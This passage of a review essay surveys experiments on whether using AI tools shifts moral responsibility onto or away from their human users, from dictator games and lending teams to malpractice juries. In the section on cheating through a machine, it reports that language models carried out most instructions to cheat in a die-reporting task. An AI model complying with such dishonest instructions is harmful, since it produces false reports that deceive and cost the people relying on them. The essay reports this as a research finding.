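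A Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect the researchers expected. Hou and colleagues assumed that a typical effect would be about a quarter of a place in the ranking. The Bayes factor of 2.64 for users of language models would have fallen to 1.50 if they had expected effects half that size, and risen to 3.85, which counts as moderate evidence for no effect, if they had expected effects 50% larger. A small effect on how people judge users of language models is therefore still possible.

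The Doomsday packet made people much more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, so one session could change some opinions. It did not noticeably change how they ranked the responsibility of users (BF₀₁ = 4.83) or developers (BF₀₁ = 3.27). Perhaps warnings about catastrophe are irrelevant to who should answer for a botched briefing, but the study still does not show that any text could have changed those rankings.

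### Machines, tools and companions

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) used videos instead of articles. They showed 470 people either a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or no video. The machine video explained how the models generate text, so it was a mechanistic description in the full sense. The tool video described what the models are good for, and the companion video presented them as possible social partners with intentions of their own.

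Participants then rated how far language models have 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or having intentions, on a seven-point scale. Those who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than everyone else (2.76 against 2.40). The machine and tool videos made no difference to these ratings, probably because viewers already thought of language models roughly that way. *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025) also found that 529 people attributed similar minds to language models whether they had read a news story with human-like metaphors or one with computational metaphors. When people already see little mind in a chatbot, it seems easier to persuade them to see more than to see less.

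The mechanical videos did change other attitudes. People who watched the tool video trusted the models' outputs more than those who watched the companion video (4.77 against 4.31). The tool video also made people more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted (5.39, against 4.70 for people who watched no video). The machine video raised this confidence too, and made people feel more positive about language models.

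These attitudes are distinct from responsibility, and it isn't obvious how they would affect it. A caseworker who trusts the score more may check fewer files and feel that any mistake is the tool's fault. But if she also feels more in control of the tool, she may hold herself responsible for its mistakes.

Beliefs about an AI's mind don't reliably predict whether people will blame it either. Nguyen and colleagues found that jurors who saw more agency or feeling in the AI systems they used themselves were only slightly more likely to fault the AI in their case (correlations of 0.12 and 0.11). Epstein and colleagues found a much stronger correlation (0.50) in the story that ended with a fine, but they asked about the particular AI in the story. People may judge a particular case without consulting their general opinion of AI, much as they blame a wrongdoer without consulting their views on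 free will.

A follow-up with 604 people also measured behavior. Participants answered factual questions with the help of prepared AI responses, some of which contradicted themselves. People who had seen the machine video were less likely to go along with the self-contradictory responses. This is weak evidence against the prediction that mechanical language makes outputs seem authoritative, at least when the mistakes are visible in the text. The finding may not apply to the caseworker's score, because a single number cannot contain a visible contradiction.

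### Why the results differ

The clearest positive result comes from the AI art study, in which the descriptions also changed what the AI and the artist did. When researchers held the events roughly constant and changed only the words, the average effects were close to zero. The simplest reading is that people respond to who did what, and that wording matters mainly when it changes their view of who did what. "The decision is yours" might therefore have more effect than "I am only a statistical model", because it describes the caseworker's role.

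The art study also asked people to judge the same AI they had just read about. Hou and colleagues instead gave people general reading and then asked about unrelated restaurants, teachers and city offices. For the wording to affect their judgments, readers would have had to apply an article about neural networks to a chatbot that gets a restaurant's opening hours wrong. The caseworker's situation is more like the art study in this respect, since the words on her screen describe the tool she is using. However, the students who read about Dr. A.I. also judged a single vivid case, and their average ratings did not differ, so a vivid case is evidently not enough to make the wording change average ratings.

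Some measures could miss small effects. If a participant raises the user's share of the blame from 60 to 80 percent, her ranking stays the same because the user was already first. A finer scale would show the change, such as the slider in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), which participants moved between themselves and a teammate to show who was more responsible. But a fine scale doesn't help if people mostly choose a few points on it, and the students' ratings of Dr. A.I. were bunched at 0, 50 and 100.

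Familiarity with AI may explain some of the rest. The art study dates from 2020, before ChatGPT, while 89 percent of the participants in the 2026 study had used a chatbot. People who already know what a chatbot is may rely less on someone else's description of it. Experience may also explain a difference between two robot studies. Factory workers saw a robot as more human-like when it was described as waiting patiently through the lunch break instead of switching to idle mode, but a later study with technology students did not find this effect. The two studies used different methods, so experience may not be the reason.

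People who are used to AI can still be influenced by how others present it. The magazine Success describes an experiment in which 1,261 managers and executives reviewed documents containing planted errors. Some believed the documents came from an unnamed AI tool, and others believed they came from an AI team member called Alex-3. The differences were small overall, but managers whose companies already treated AI as an "employee" monitored the AI teammate's work 16 percent less closely than the tool's. This result comes from one subgroup and concerns checking, not responsibility. Still, it raises the possibility that a description of AI has more influence once a workplace has adopted that description, an effect that hour-long experiments cannot detect. Repetition could also weaken a description's influence, because a caseworker who sees the same sentence above every file might stop reading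 it within a week.

An experiment could test the two halves of that sentence by showing each user "I am only a statistical model", "the decision is yours", both or neither, and asking them to rate their responsibility for decisions they had just made. To detect an effect of about 0.12 from the first half, the rough estimate for language models above, researchers would need around 1,100 people who saw those words and 1,100 who did not.

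## The view that AI takes responsibility off the person

If the fraud score takes some of the responsibility for the stopped payment, the caseworker may be left with less. This could happen in three ways. She might share the decision with the tool, much as Darley and Latané's students may have shared an emergency with the other listeners. The tool might distance her from the act, so that she only clicks a button and a program takes away someone's rent money. Or she might use the tool as an excuse, persuading herself that its judgment is better than hers because believing so spares her a hard decision.

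These three explanations need different evidence. Sharing should lower responsibility even for people who gain nothing by it. Distance should lower it with any machine between a person and the outcome, however simple. An excuse should work only when people are unsure what the AI will do or how good it is, because they cannot easily fool themselves about a tool they understand.

Several experiments support the view that AI lowers responsibility in at least one of these ways, although others have found the opposite. The experiments below test how working with an AI affects responsibility, not the added effect of a mechanistic self-description.

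### Giving away a hard choice

The best case for the view begins with people's choices. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports two experiments with 5,639 participants in total. In the main version, the researchers planned to give $5 in the participant's name to a charity that would buy a mosquito net for one child. The participant had 20 seconds to switch to a $7 donation that would buy vitamin A for seven children. She could also hand over the choice to another participant or to an AI, depending on her group. If she did, she would never learn which charity got the money. The researchers actually made the donation for one participant in ten.

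In the first experiment, which mostly involved students, 17 percent delegated when they could delegate to an AI and 6.75 percent when they could delegate to a person. In the second, with broader samples from Germany and the United States, the shares were 27.8 and 18.3 percent. Earlier studies had mostly found that people do not want machines to make moral decisions, but those studies usually involved hypothetical cases or other people's decisions.

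Participants in the second experiment also rated how responsible they wanted to be, how responsible they felt, and how much of a duty they had to decide. Those who delegated gave ratings about 0.76 points lower on a five-point scale than those who kept the decision, and this gap was 0.24 points larger when the alternative was an AI rather than a person. Most of that difference came from people who kept the decision, whose ratings were 0.16 points higher when the alternative was an AI. By these figures, people who delegated to an AI gave ratings only about 0.08 points lower than people who delegated to a person.

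The participants had also chosen for themselves whether to delegate. Someone who feels little responsibility for a donation may be more willing to delegate the decision, and Hüholt and Szech accept that they can't tell whether that feeling came before the delegation or after it.

Participants in the first experiment explained their choices in their own words. Of 400 people who could delegate to an AI, 68 did, and 13 of them said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Of 400 who could delegate to a person, 27 did, and 12 of them gave that reason. Most of the difference came from people who thought the AI would make a better decision. Thirty people said this about the AI, and one said it about a person.

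These answers suggest that people chose the AI because they trusted it, and Hüholt and Szech suspect that this trust was partly self-serving. They had told participants nothing about how the AI worked, which left people free to think well of it. To test this, they gave some participants in the second experiment a hypothetical version of the choice. People who could delegate to an AI rated its ability to make moral decisions at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical (d = 0.17). People who could delegate only to another person rated AI at 2.47 in both versions. Participants were randomly assigned to a version, so existing attitudes to AI are unlikely to explain the difference.

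This is the most direct evidence for the excuse route, but it has another possible explanation. Participants may have inferred that the research team thought the AI was competent, because the team let it spend real money on children's health. They had no such reason to infer this in the hypothetical version.

Real stakes also raised delegation to the AI from 25.9 to 29.7 percent, as expected if people use it to escape a burden. But real stakes lowered delegation to another person from 20.7 to 15.9 percent, which Hüholt and Szech had not predicted. The researchers suggest that people may feel they should make the decision themselves if a human has to make it. Distance cannot easily explain the preference for the AI, since delegating to either the AI or another person would have spared people both the choice and the news of its outcome.

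### Cheating through a machine

People may also use a machine to do something they would be ashamed to do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned a cent for each point they reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60.

In Study 1, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program to do it. Depending on their group, they instructed the program by writing a rule for each possible roll, choosing one of three sets of example reports to train it on, or setting a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". Study 2 had 801 participants and made delegation optional. The table gives the share of participants who were completely honest. Its last three rows count only those who delegated.

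| Method | Honest | 95% interval, Study 1 | 95% interval, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls oneself | about 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| Writing rules | about 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Choosing training data | about 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| Setting a goal | about 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

A participant who tells the program to report a six whenever she rolls a one cannot claim she didn't know it would make a false report. Honesty still fell by about 20 points with this method, which the researchers had not expected. The most likely explanation seems to be that having the program make the false report distances her from the lie.

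The further fall from 75 to 15 percent seems to come more from having an excuse. Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to tell the program what to report. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, Zoe Rahwan compares this to telling someone to "minimize my tax burden" and looking the other way.

However, the figure for the dial may exaggerate the dishonesty. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest. A person who set it at random would have counted as honest about 14 percent of the time. Some participants may have chosen a middle setting without thinking of it as an instruction to lie. New labels for the two ends did not change the result, but they would not have helped anyone who misunderstood the middle settings.

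The researchers predicted that more participants in Study 2 would delegate if they could use the vaguer methods. About half delegated regardless of which method they had, so people did not seem to be looking for an excuse.

The machine also seems to matter less than the vagueness of the instructions. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they did not ask for significantly more from a machine than from a human (p = 0.12). In a similar experiment on declaring income for tax, people intended machines to declare 82.9 percent of the income and humans 85.0 percent. A manager who wants to avoid knowing how her targets get met could give vague orders to a human assistant too, but the assistant might refuse. Human agents carried out about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, while language models, including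 GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 60 to 95 percent.

None of this work measured responsibility directly. Köbis and colleagues asked about moral emotions at the end but found no clear pattern. People may have cheated more because they felt less responsible, or because they assumed that any setting the researchers offered on the dial was acceptable.

### Observers and the driver's assistant

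Observers also give AI a share of the responsibility. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people to judge a driver who reaches a junction in poor visibility while a car with right of way approaches. The driver's car has an AI assistant that advises by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The assistant is either active or inactive, and the driver either crashes or avoids a crash. A follow-up study gave 194 people the crash story with a non-AI warning device. Participants rated responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100.

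| Story | Change in driver's rating when the system was active | Change in the system's rating |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistant, crash | −28 | +47 |
| AI assistant, no crash | −43 | +137 |
| Device without AI, crash | −17 | −14 |

Participants strongly agreed that the AI assistant was a tool, but they still held it responsible, and whether it spoke or vibrated made no difference. They also gave it much more credit than blame. When the driver avoided the crash, they rated the assistant about as responsible as the driver, but after a crash they rated it 68 points lower. Similarly, a fraud tool might get credit for the fraud it catches, while the caseworker takes most of the blame when it flags an honest claimant.

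Longin and colleagues conclude that people share responsibility with AI but not with ordinary devices. The ratings of the two systems support this, since the AI's rating rose after a crash and the plain device's did not, but the ratings of the driver are less clear. Longin and colleagues count the driver's 17-point fall with the plain device as no effect (p = 0.156), yet the interval they report for it is about 6 to 29 points. The interval for the 28-point fall with the AI is 17 to 38, so the difference between the two falls could easily be due to chance. A working warning system may make a driver seem somewhat less responsible for a crash whether or not it uses AI.

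### Working with Bobby

Sharing can explain the caseworker's case only if people feel the effect themselves when a machine could act in their place. *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) tested something close to this in two experiments with 123 and 102 people. Participants watched a circle grow and pressed a key to stop it. They lost fewer points the longer they waited, but they lost the most if the circle turned red before it was stopped. Sometimes they worked alone, and sometimes with Bobby, a program shown on the screen as a smiling face. Bobby could also stop the circle, and did so on about 30 percent of trials.

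The researchers left out trials on which the participant did nothing. On the rest, participants rated their control over the outcome at 68.7 out of 100 when working alone and 63.5 when working with Bobby (d = 0.28). In the second experiment, the ratings were 71.6 and 62.0 (d = 0.58). When Bobby could only watch, the rating was 69.7, which did not differ reliably from working alone. So Bobby's ability to act, rather than the face on the screen, lowered people's sense of control. In Dolan (2026), *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*, Le explains that thinking about what the partner might do interferes with people's own decision about whether to act.

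Dolan also writes that participants felt less responsible, but they rated their control, not their responsibility. A parent may have little control over a teenager and still feel responsible for him. A second measure in the experiments gave the opposite result. People usually judge the gap between an action and its effect to be shorter when they caused the effect, and in both experiments participants judged it slightly shorter with Bobby than alone. Le and colleagues read this as a stronger unconscious sense of having caused the outcome, though researchers dispute whether this shortening reflects intention or only cause and effect.

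### Splitting money with a computer

Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) asked about responsibility itself in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, and their result is the one critics of the view can most easily cite. They used a dictator game, in which one person (the dictator) divides money and another has to accept the division. The recipient cannot retaliate, so a dictator who shares probably does so out of concern for the recipient or for her own image.

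In their version, a dictator working alone chose either €12 for herself and €2 for the recipient, or €10 for each. Other dictators had a partner, either another participant or a computer. With a partner, the payments were as follows.

| | Partner chooses unequal | Partner chooses equal |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator chooses unequal | €12 for the dictator, €12 for the partner, €2 for the recipient | €10 each |
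| Dictator chooses equal | €10 each | €10 each |

The computer chose the unequal split as often as people had in earlier sessions, and the dictators knew this. Another participant collected the computer's payment, so the dictator's choice affected the same number of people as with a human partner. Before learning the outcome, dictators rated how responsible and how guilty they would feel if the recipient got only €2.

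Kirchkamp and Strobel found no reliable difference in how responsible or guilty dictators felt with a computer partner and with a human one. On a 100-point scale, dictators with a computer felt 2.35 points less responsible for the outcome (interval from 8.9 lower to 4.2 higher) and 0.9 points more guilty (interval from 10.4 lower to 12.2 higher). The researchers had predicted that people would feel more responsible with a computer, because a computer cannot take a share of the responsibility.

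But this result does not show that a computer leaves a person's responsibility unchanged. To test that, we have to compare dictators who had a computer partner with dictators who had no partner. Dictators working alone felt 14.05 points more responsible than those with a human partner, so they felt more responsible than those with a computer by

14.05 + 2.35 = 16.4 points

The dictator groups were about the same size, so the interval around this gap should run from roughly 10 to 23 points. Recipients also held dictators with a computer partner less responsible than dictators who had decided alone (p = 0.006). The study is therefore evidence against the idea that machines are special, but it supports the idea that people share responsibility with them.

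The experiment is a good test of shared responsibility because each dictator could guarantee the equal split by choosing it. Dictators with a partner had just as much power to protect the recipient, but they still felt less responsible. A caseworker who can overrule a score is in much the same position. Dictators paired with the computer also had little excuse, since they knew how it chose.

Although dictators who had partners felt less responsible, neither their guilt nor the share who chose the unequal split differed reliably from those of dictators who decided alone. But with about 61 dictators in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more.

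Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, used the same kind of game with ChatGPT. Each participant divided $10 with a recipient and could involve ChatGPT, which then carried out the transfer by sending the recipient a payment code. Around 35 percent involved ChatGPT, even though this made the experiment take much longer, and they gave significantly less money than those who didn't.

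Selfishness is unlikely to explain the effect, even though participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT. Those who generally care more about others were more likely to involve it, and they would normally give more. Participants who thought ChatGPT bore more responsibility for the transfer were also more likely to use it, which fits both sharing responsibility with it and using it as an excuse. To rule out distance as the cause, Tontrup and Sprigman ran a control condition in which an ordinary computer program followed the same steps. They attribute the effect to ChatGPT's apparent ability to take responsibility.

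### Does it help to know that the partner is a machine?

If people share responsibility only with something that seems to make choices, describing an AI mechanistically should restore the responsibility they would otherwise share with it. Le and colleagues cite some evidence for this from an earlier study, in which people felt less in control when they worked with a robot but not with a mechanical pump. The description of Bobby was also far from mechanistic, since participants learned that he would feel "sad" if nobody stopped the circle.

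Other evidence suggests that people share responsibility with plain machines too. *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners* describes three experiments in which participants reported less control when they had a partner, whether the researchers described it as a human, a robotic avatar or a preprogrammed computer. Longin and colleagues' participants held the driver less responsible when the driving assistant was active, even though they thought of the assistant as a tool.

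A mechanical description might fail to return responsibility to the user. Dictators rated the computer about 15 points less responsible than a human partner, but they did not feel more responsible themselves. This suggests that people do not treat responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided up. If so, a caseworker who reads "I am only a statistical model" could blame the tool less without blaming herself more.

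A mechanistic self-description might affect people differently if they are using the AI as an excuse. Hüholt and Szech's participants could think highly of the AI because they knew nothing about it. A caseworker who reads that the tool wrongly flags one honest claimant in twenty would find it harder to believe that its judgment is better than hers. But "I am only a statistical model" does not give her an error rate, and it might even make her think more highly of the tool.

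### The responsibility gap

Kirchkamp and Strobel argue that a computer can cause an outcome but does not meet the control and knowledge conditions for moral responsibility. They also argue that it cannot suffer from blame, an ability that some writers consider necessary for moral responsibility. If they are right, people who feel that an AI has taken some of their moral responsibility are mistaken, because the AI cannot hold any.

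In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that in some cases nobody can be held responsible for what a machine does. Normally the operator is responsible because she can predict and control the machine. If she uses it properly and it still fails, we hold the manufacturer responsible. But a machine that learns can change its own rules as it works, until neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do. It would then be unfair to blame either of them, and blaming the machine makes no sense. Matthias called this a responsibility gap.

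The main reply is that people remain answerable for designing the system, putting it into use and acting on its outputs. They may have known that it would make mistakes even if they could not predict which ones. Suppose an office stops 1,000 payments because a tool flagged them, and about one in twenty of its flags is wrong. Nobody can say in advance which claimants are honest, but the managers know that about 50 are, and they chose to go ahead. We hold a dog's owner answerable for a bite on similar grounds, even if the dog had never bitten anyone before.

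Matthias's defenders can respond that being answerable is not the same as being to blame. Suppose the developers tested the tool carefully, the managers had good reasons to buy it, and the caseworker read the whole file, but the score was still wrong in a way nobody could have noticed. The office is answerable, so it should pay the claimant back and apologise, but perhaps nobody deserves blame. I think this is right, but it is not unique to AI. A well-built bridge can collapse in an earthquake stronger than anyone had reason to expect, and we accept that nobody is at fault. Machines that keep learning after release could make such cases more common.

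Hüholt and Szech worry that a strong demand for delegating moral decisions to AI will make responsibility gaps worse. That demand could lead to more decisions for which nobody feels responsible, but someone may still deserve the blame for them.

Matthias's argument is weak when applied to a fraud model that its developers train once, test on past claims and then leave unchanged. The office can measure how often such a tool is wrong, and it is at fault if it does not try. The managers who chose the tool are probably more to blame than the caseworker, though she would share the blame if she had not opened the file.

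## The view that AI puts more responsibility on the person

The fraud score might also leave the caseworker with more of the responsibility. If a colleague had recommended stopping the payment, people could blame the colleague's judgment as well as hers. But the score came from a program that can only do what its developers built and trained it to do, so anyone looking for someone who could have decided differently will find her first.

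### Blame in a lending team

Greg Nyilasy and three colleagues tested this idea on 1,801 people in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*. In Study 1, participants imagined working at a bank, where they approved loans and set the amounts with a teammate who was either a colleague or an AI system. Customers then complained of discrimination, and an internal audit found the team responsible. The story didn't indicate which teammate had made the mistake. Participants divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, where a higher number meant more for themselves.

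The other three studies used similar stories. In some versions, participants judged another employee instead of themselves. The table shows the average share that the human got.

| Study | Participants | Who was judged, and for what | AI teammate | Human teammate | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Oneself, discrimination | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 602 across both versions | An employee, falsified client records | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
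| 2 | | An employee, misnumbered files | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 296 | Oneself, loans that clients could not repay | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 601 across both versions | An employee called Jo, discrimination | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
| 4 | | Oneself, discrimination | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

The human got 7 to 13 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI. (The paper's summary gives 14 points for the falsified records, but its other statistics fit 13.) The Study 1 result is the least certain, with a rough interval from 0.5 to 13.5 points. How serious the harm was made no reliable difference in Study 2.

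Nyilasy and colleagues emphasise that people accepted more responsibility with an AI teammate than with a human one, even when they were judging themselves and had done nothing wrong in the story. This is surprising because an AI teammate seems easy to blame. Participants still assigned themselves less responsibility than they assigned Jo, by about 8 points with an AI teammate and 10 with a human one. The AI took less of the blame than a human teammate would have, but in Study 1 participants still gave it slightly more than half of the responsibility.

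When both teammates were human, most people put the slider near the middle. When one was an AI, the answers in Study 2 varied much more. For the falsified records, the standard deviation was about 23 points, compared with 11 for two humans. Some participants probably blamed the AI for most of the mistake, even though the average shifted toward the human teammate.

### Who was free to do otherwise?

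Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy, the degree to which people see an agent as free to depart from its instructions or design. A bank's AI works within its code, its training data and the limits the bank sets, whereas a loan officer can question a procedure or refuse to follow it. People therefore see the officer as the one with discretion and hold her responsible for how she used it. The AI's position is like that of Volkswagen's mechanics in the company's emissions scandal, who got less blame than the executives who had pressured them.

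In Study 2, participants also used sliders to compare how autonomous the two teammates were. Having an AI teammate raised the human's score by 17.62 points, and each of these points went with 0.30 more points of responsibility. The part of the effect that perceived autonomy accounts for is therefore

17.62 × 0.30 ≈ 5.3 points

The total effect was 12.15 points, so something else explains more than half of it. There was little evidence for two possible explanations. People rated the AI as having less of a mind than a human teammate, but these ratings did not predict how they divided responsibility. Having an AI teammate also did not make people feel that their worth at work was under threat, and those who did feel threatened accepted less responsibility.

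If this explanation is right, seeing an AI as a mechanism should raise the responsibility of the person using it. A program that only follows its code has little autonomy, and "I am only a statistical model" is a reminder of that. But the studies tested whether responsibility differs between AI and human teammates. They did not vary how anyone described the AI, so they did not test the effect of a mechanistic self-description.

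That effect would probably be small. Suppose the sentence on the caseworker's screen raised her perceived autonomy, relative to the tool's, by 5 points. If each point of autonomy added 0.30 points of responsibility, her share would rise by 1.5 points, or about 0.07 standard deviations. An experiment would need well over 3,000 people per group to detect this reliably, so the wording experiments, which found average effects close to zero, could have missed it.

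The 0.30 may be misleading, because the researchers measured perceived autonomy without changing it. Participants rated autonomy after dividing the responsibility, using the same kind of slider for both. Someone who had just put most of the responsibility on the employee might then rate the employee as more autonomous to be consistent. The ratings of mind used a different scale and concerned only the teammate, so they were less likely to match the responsibility scores. No study measured both autonomy and mind, so it is hard to conclude that one matters and the other doesn't.

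A better test would change how autonomous an AI seems and measure whether people then assign responsibility differently. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) tried this in the last of three studies in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, but their materials failed to change how autonomous participants thought the AI was. In participants' written explanations, the most important factor seemed to be whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine at all. Those who did blamed the AI as much as anyone else, while those who didn't left it out. This could explain much of what happened in the lending studies without reference to autonomy, as well as why people disagreed so much about the AI teammate.

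Participants in those three studies blamed both developers and users heavily. The lending studies could not have found this, because their slider made participants divide all the responsibility between the two teammates, even if they thought the bank or the software vendor was mainly at fault. Anyone who also thought that an AI cannot be responsible had to put the slider at the human's end. Similarly, the jurors who could no longer fault an AI had to give its share of the blame to someone else.

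The evidence from the lending studies is also limited because they were not preregistered and all used imagined cases at a bank. A real loan officer who could lose her job might be less willing to accept the blame. No version had the employee working alone, so the studies show that an AI teammate takes less responsibility off a person than a human teammate does, but not whether it adds to the responsibility she would have had by herself.

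### The operators at Three Mile Island

People can also end up with the blame because of how organisations respond to an accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) calls a human who takes the blame for a failure of an automated system they barely controlled a "moral crumple zone". Elish compares the operator, who absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

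One of her main examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. At 4 am on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, and a relief valve opened to release pressure. The valve then jammed open, and cooling water drained out through it. Backup pipes should have supplied more water, but workers had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this.

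The control room also had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. With alarms going off, they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of its uranium core melted.

Two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline. A presidential commission later found problems throughout the plant's organisation and recommended better control-room design, but also stated that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but objects that blaming them drew attention away from the control room's designers and from managers who had known about the clogging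 for weeks and kept the reactor running.

Formal rules can also put the blame on the person, even without press coverage. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft. An autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, although research shows that people are bad at taking control suddenly in an emergency. If the handover goes wrong, the autopilot has still met that standard, so only the pilot can be said to have failed.

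Elish's claim is therefore about institutions, while the lending studies are about how individuals judge. Either could be right without the other. The pilot would be formally accountable even if every passenger thought the autopilot was free to choose. Being blamed unfairly is part of what makes someone a moral crumple zone, but the lending studies can't show that people blame the human unfairly, because their stories leave out who made the mistake.

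The two accounts also involve nearly opposite views of the machine. In the lending studies, people supposedly blame the human because the AI seems limited. In Elish's cases, people thought too highly of the machines. In 1986, for example, an aviation expert predicted that the computers on a new Airbus would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". People who believe a system is foolproof will naturally suspect the operator when it fails.

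Two famous accidents cannot show how common moral crumple zones are, and Elish does not think every automated system creates one. After the Therac-25 overdoses, a newspaper blamed a computer mistake in its headline. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had traced them to the software, and the technicians could not have known when the overdoses happened that anything was wrong. Operators seem more likely to be blamed when an accident becomes news before anyone understands it.

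### Doctors who overrule the AI

Experiments on medical negligence give people more to judge than the lending stories did, because they specify what the AI advised and what the doctor did. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked American adults to judge a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or an unusual one (4,500 mg). The doctor either followed this advice or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

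In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new American participants. They also recruited German laypeople and physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries. Both experiments were preregistered. The table shows the average ratings by the treatment the doctor gave and whether the AI had advised it.

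| Participants | Standard dose, AI advised it | Standard dose, against AI advice | Unusual dose, AI advised it | Unusual dose, against AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,356 Americans, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| 1,202 Americans, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German laypeople | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Using an AI did not by itself make the doctor look careless. In the 2020 sample, giving the standard dose raised the rating by 0.68 points, whether or not the AI had advised it. Following the AI's advice raised it by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. Participants seem to have accepted both standard practice and the AI's advice as justifications, and given the advice more weight.

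Later results were weaker and less uniform. Among Americans in 2023, giving the standard dose raised a doctor's rating by 0.29 points, and following the AI raised it by 0.42. German laypeople gave more weight to standard care than to the AI. German physicians gave more weight to the AI, and the difference in their ratings between the standard and the unusual dose could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). But in every sample, a doctor who rejected the AI's advice to give the standard dose got a lower rating than one who accepted it. When the AI advised the unusual dose, its advice conflicted with standard care, and the doctor's choice made little difference to the rating.

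Participants also knew how the treatment had turned out. Harm to the patient suggested that the AI's advice was wrong if the doctor had followed it and right if the doctor had overruled it. Even so, participants judged the doctor who had followed bad advice more leniently than the one who had ignored good advice. The caseworker's "I only followed the score" may therefore be a better defence before a jury than in a philosophical argument, especially if her colleagues would have stopped the payment too.

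Neither experiment included a doctor working without AI, so they can't show whether using AI adds to a doctor's liability. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment that did. More than 1,300 mock jurors read about radiologists who had missed something on a scan. In a case about a brain bleed, 56 percent sided with the patient when no AI was mentioned, 50 percent when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75 percent when the AI had found it. The AI seems to have added to the radiologist's blame only when it was right and the radiologist disagreed with it.

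Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suspects that people think of AI as "magic" and expect it to get everything right. Telling jurors about the AI's error rates made them more sympathetic to the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the bleed and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third.

This fits Elish's cases better than the lending studies, because jurors seem to have blamed the radiologist more when they thought highly of the machine. It also makes the effect of a mechanistic self-description harder to predict. Making an AI seem less reliable should reduce the blame for overruling it, while making it seem less free should increase the user's responsibility. "I am only a statistical model" could have either effect, and none of these experiments tested it.

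Jurors also care about how a doctor reached a decision. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up with 282 people, in which the AI had again found a bleed that the radiologist missed. Some participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and the others read that the radiologist had looked both before and after. In the single-reading group, 75 percent thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53 percent in the double-reading group, a gap of 22 points with a rough interval from 11 to 33. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a preprint of the same study, notes that the benefit may come from the second reading or from forming an opinion before seeing the AI's result.

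Jurors were deciding whether the radiologist had been careful enough, which is a different question from how much of the decision was the radiologist's own. If people simply blamed whoever had used the most discretion, jurors should have blamed the radiologist more after the double reading, because that radiologist had formed an independent opinion and kept to it against the AI. A caseworker who reads the claimant's file before looking at the score may be just as responsible for stopping the payment, but she is harder to accuse of negligence.

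These jurors all judged invented cases, without the competing expert witnesses of a real trial. Real cases are only beginning to appear. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part, according to a September 2026 article that *Augmentation or erosion?* cites.

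## What decides which way responsibility moves

People who split money together with a computer feel less responsible than people who decide alone, but people who imagine lending money beside an AI accept more of the blame than they would beside a colleague. These findings seem to conflict mostly because they come from different comparisons, kinds of decision and ways of asking about responsibility.

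### Compared with whom?

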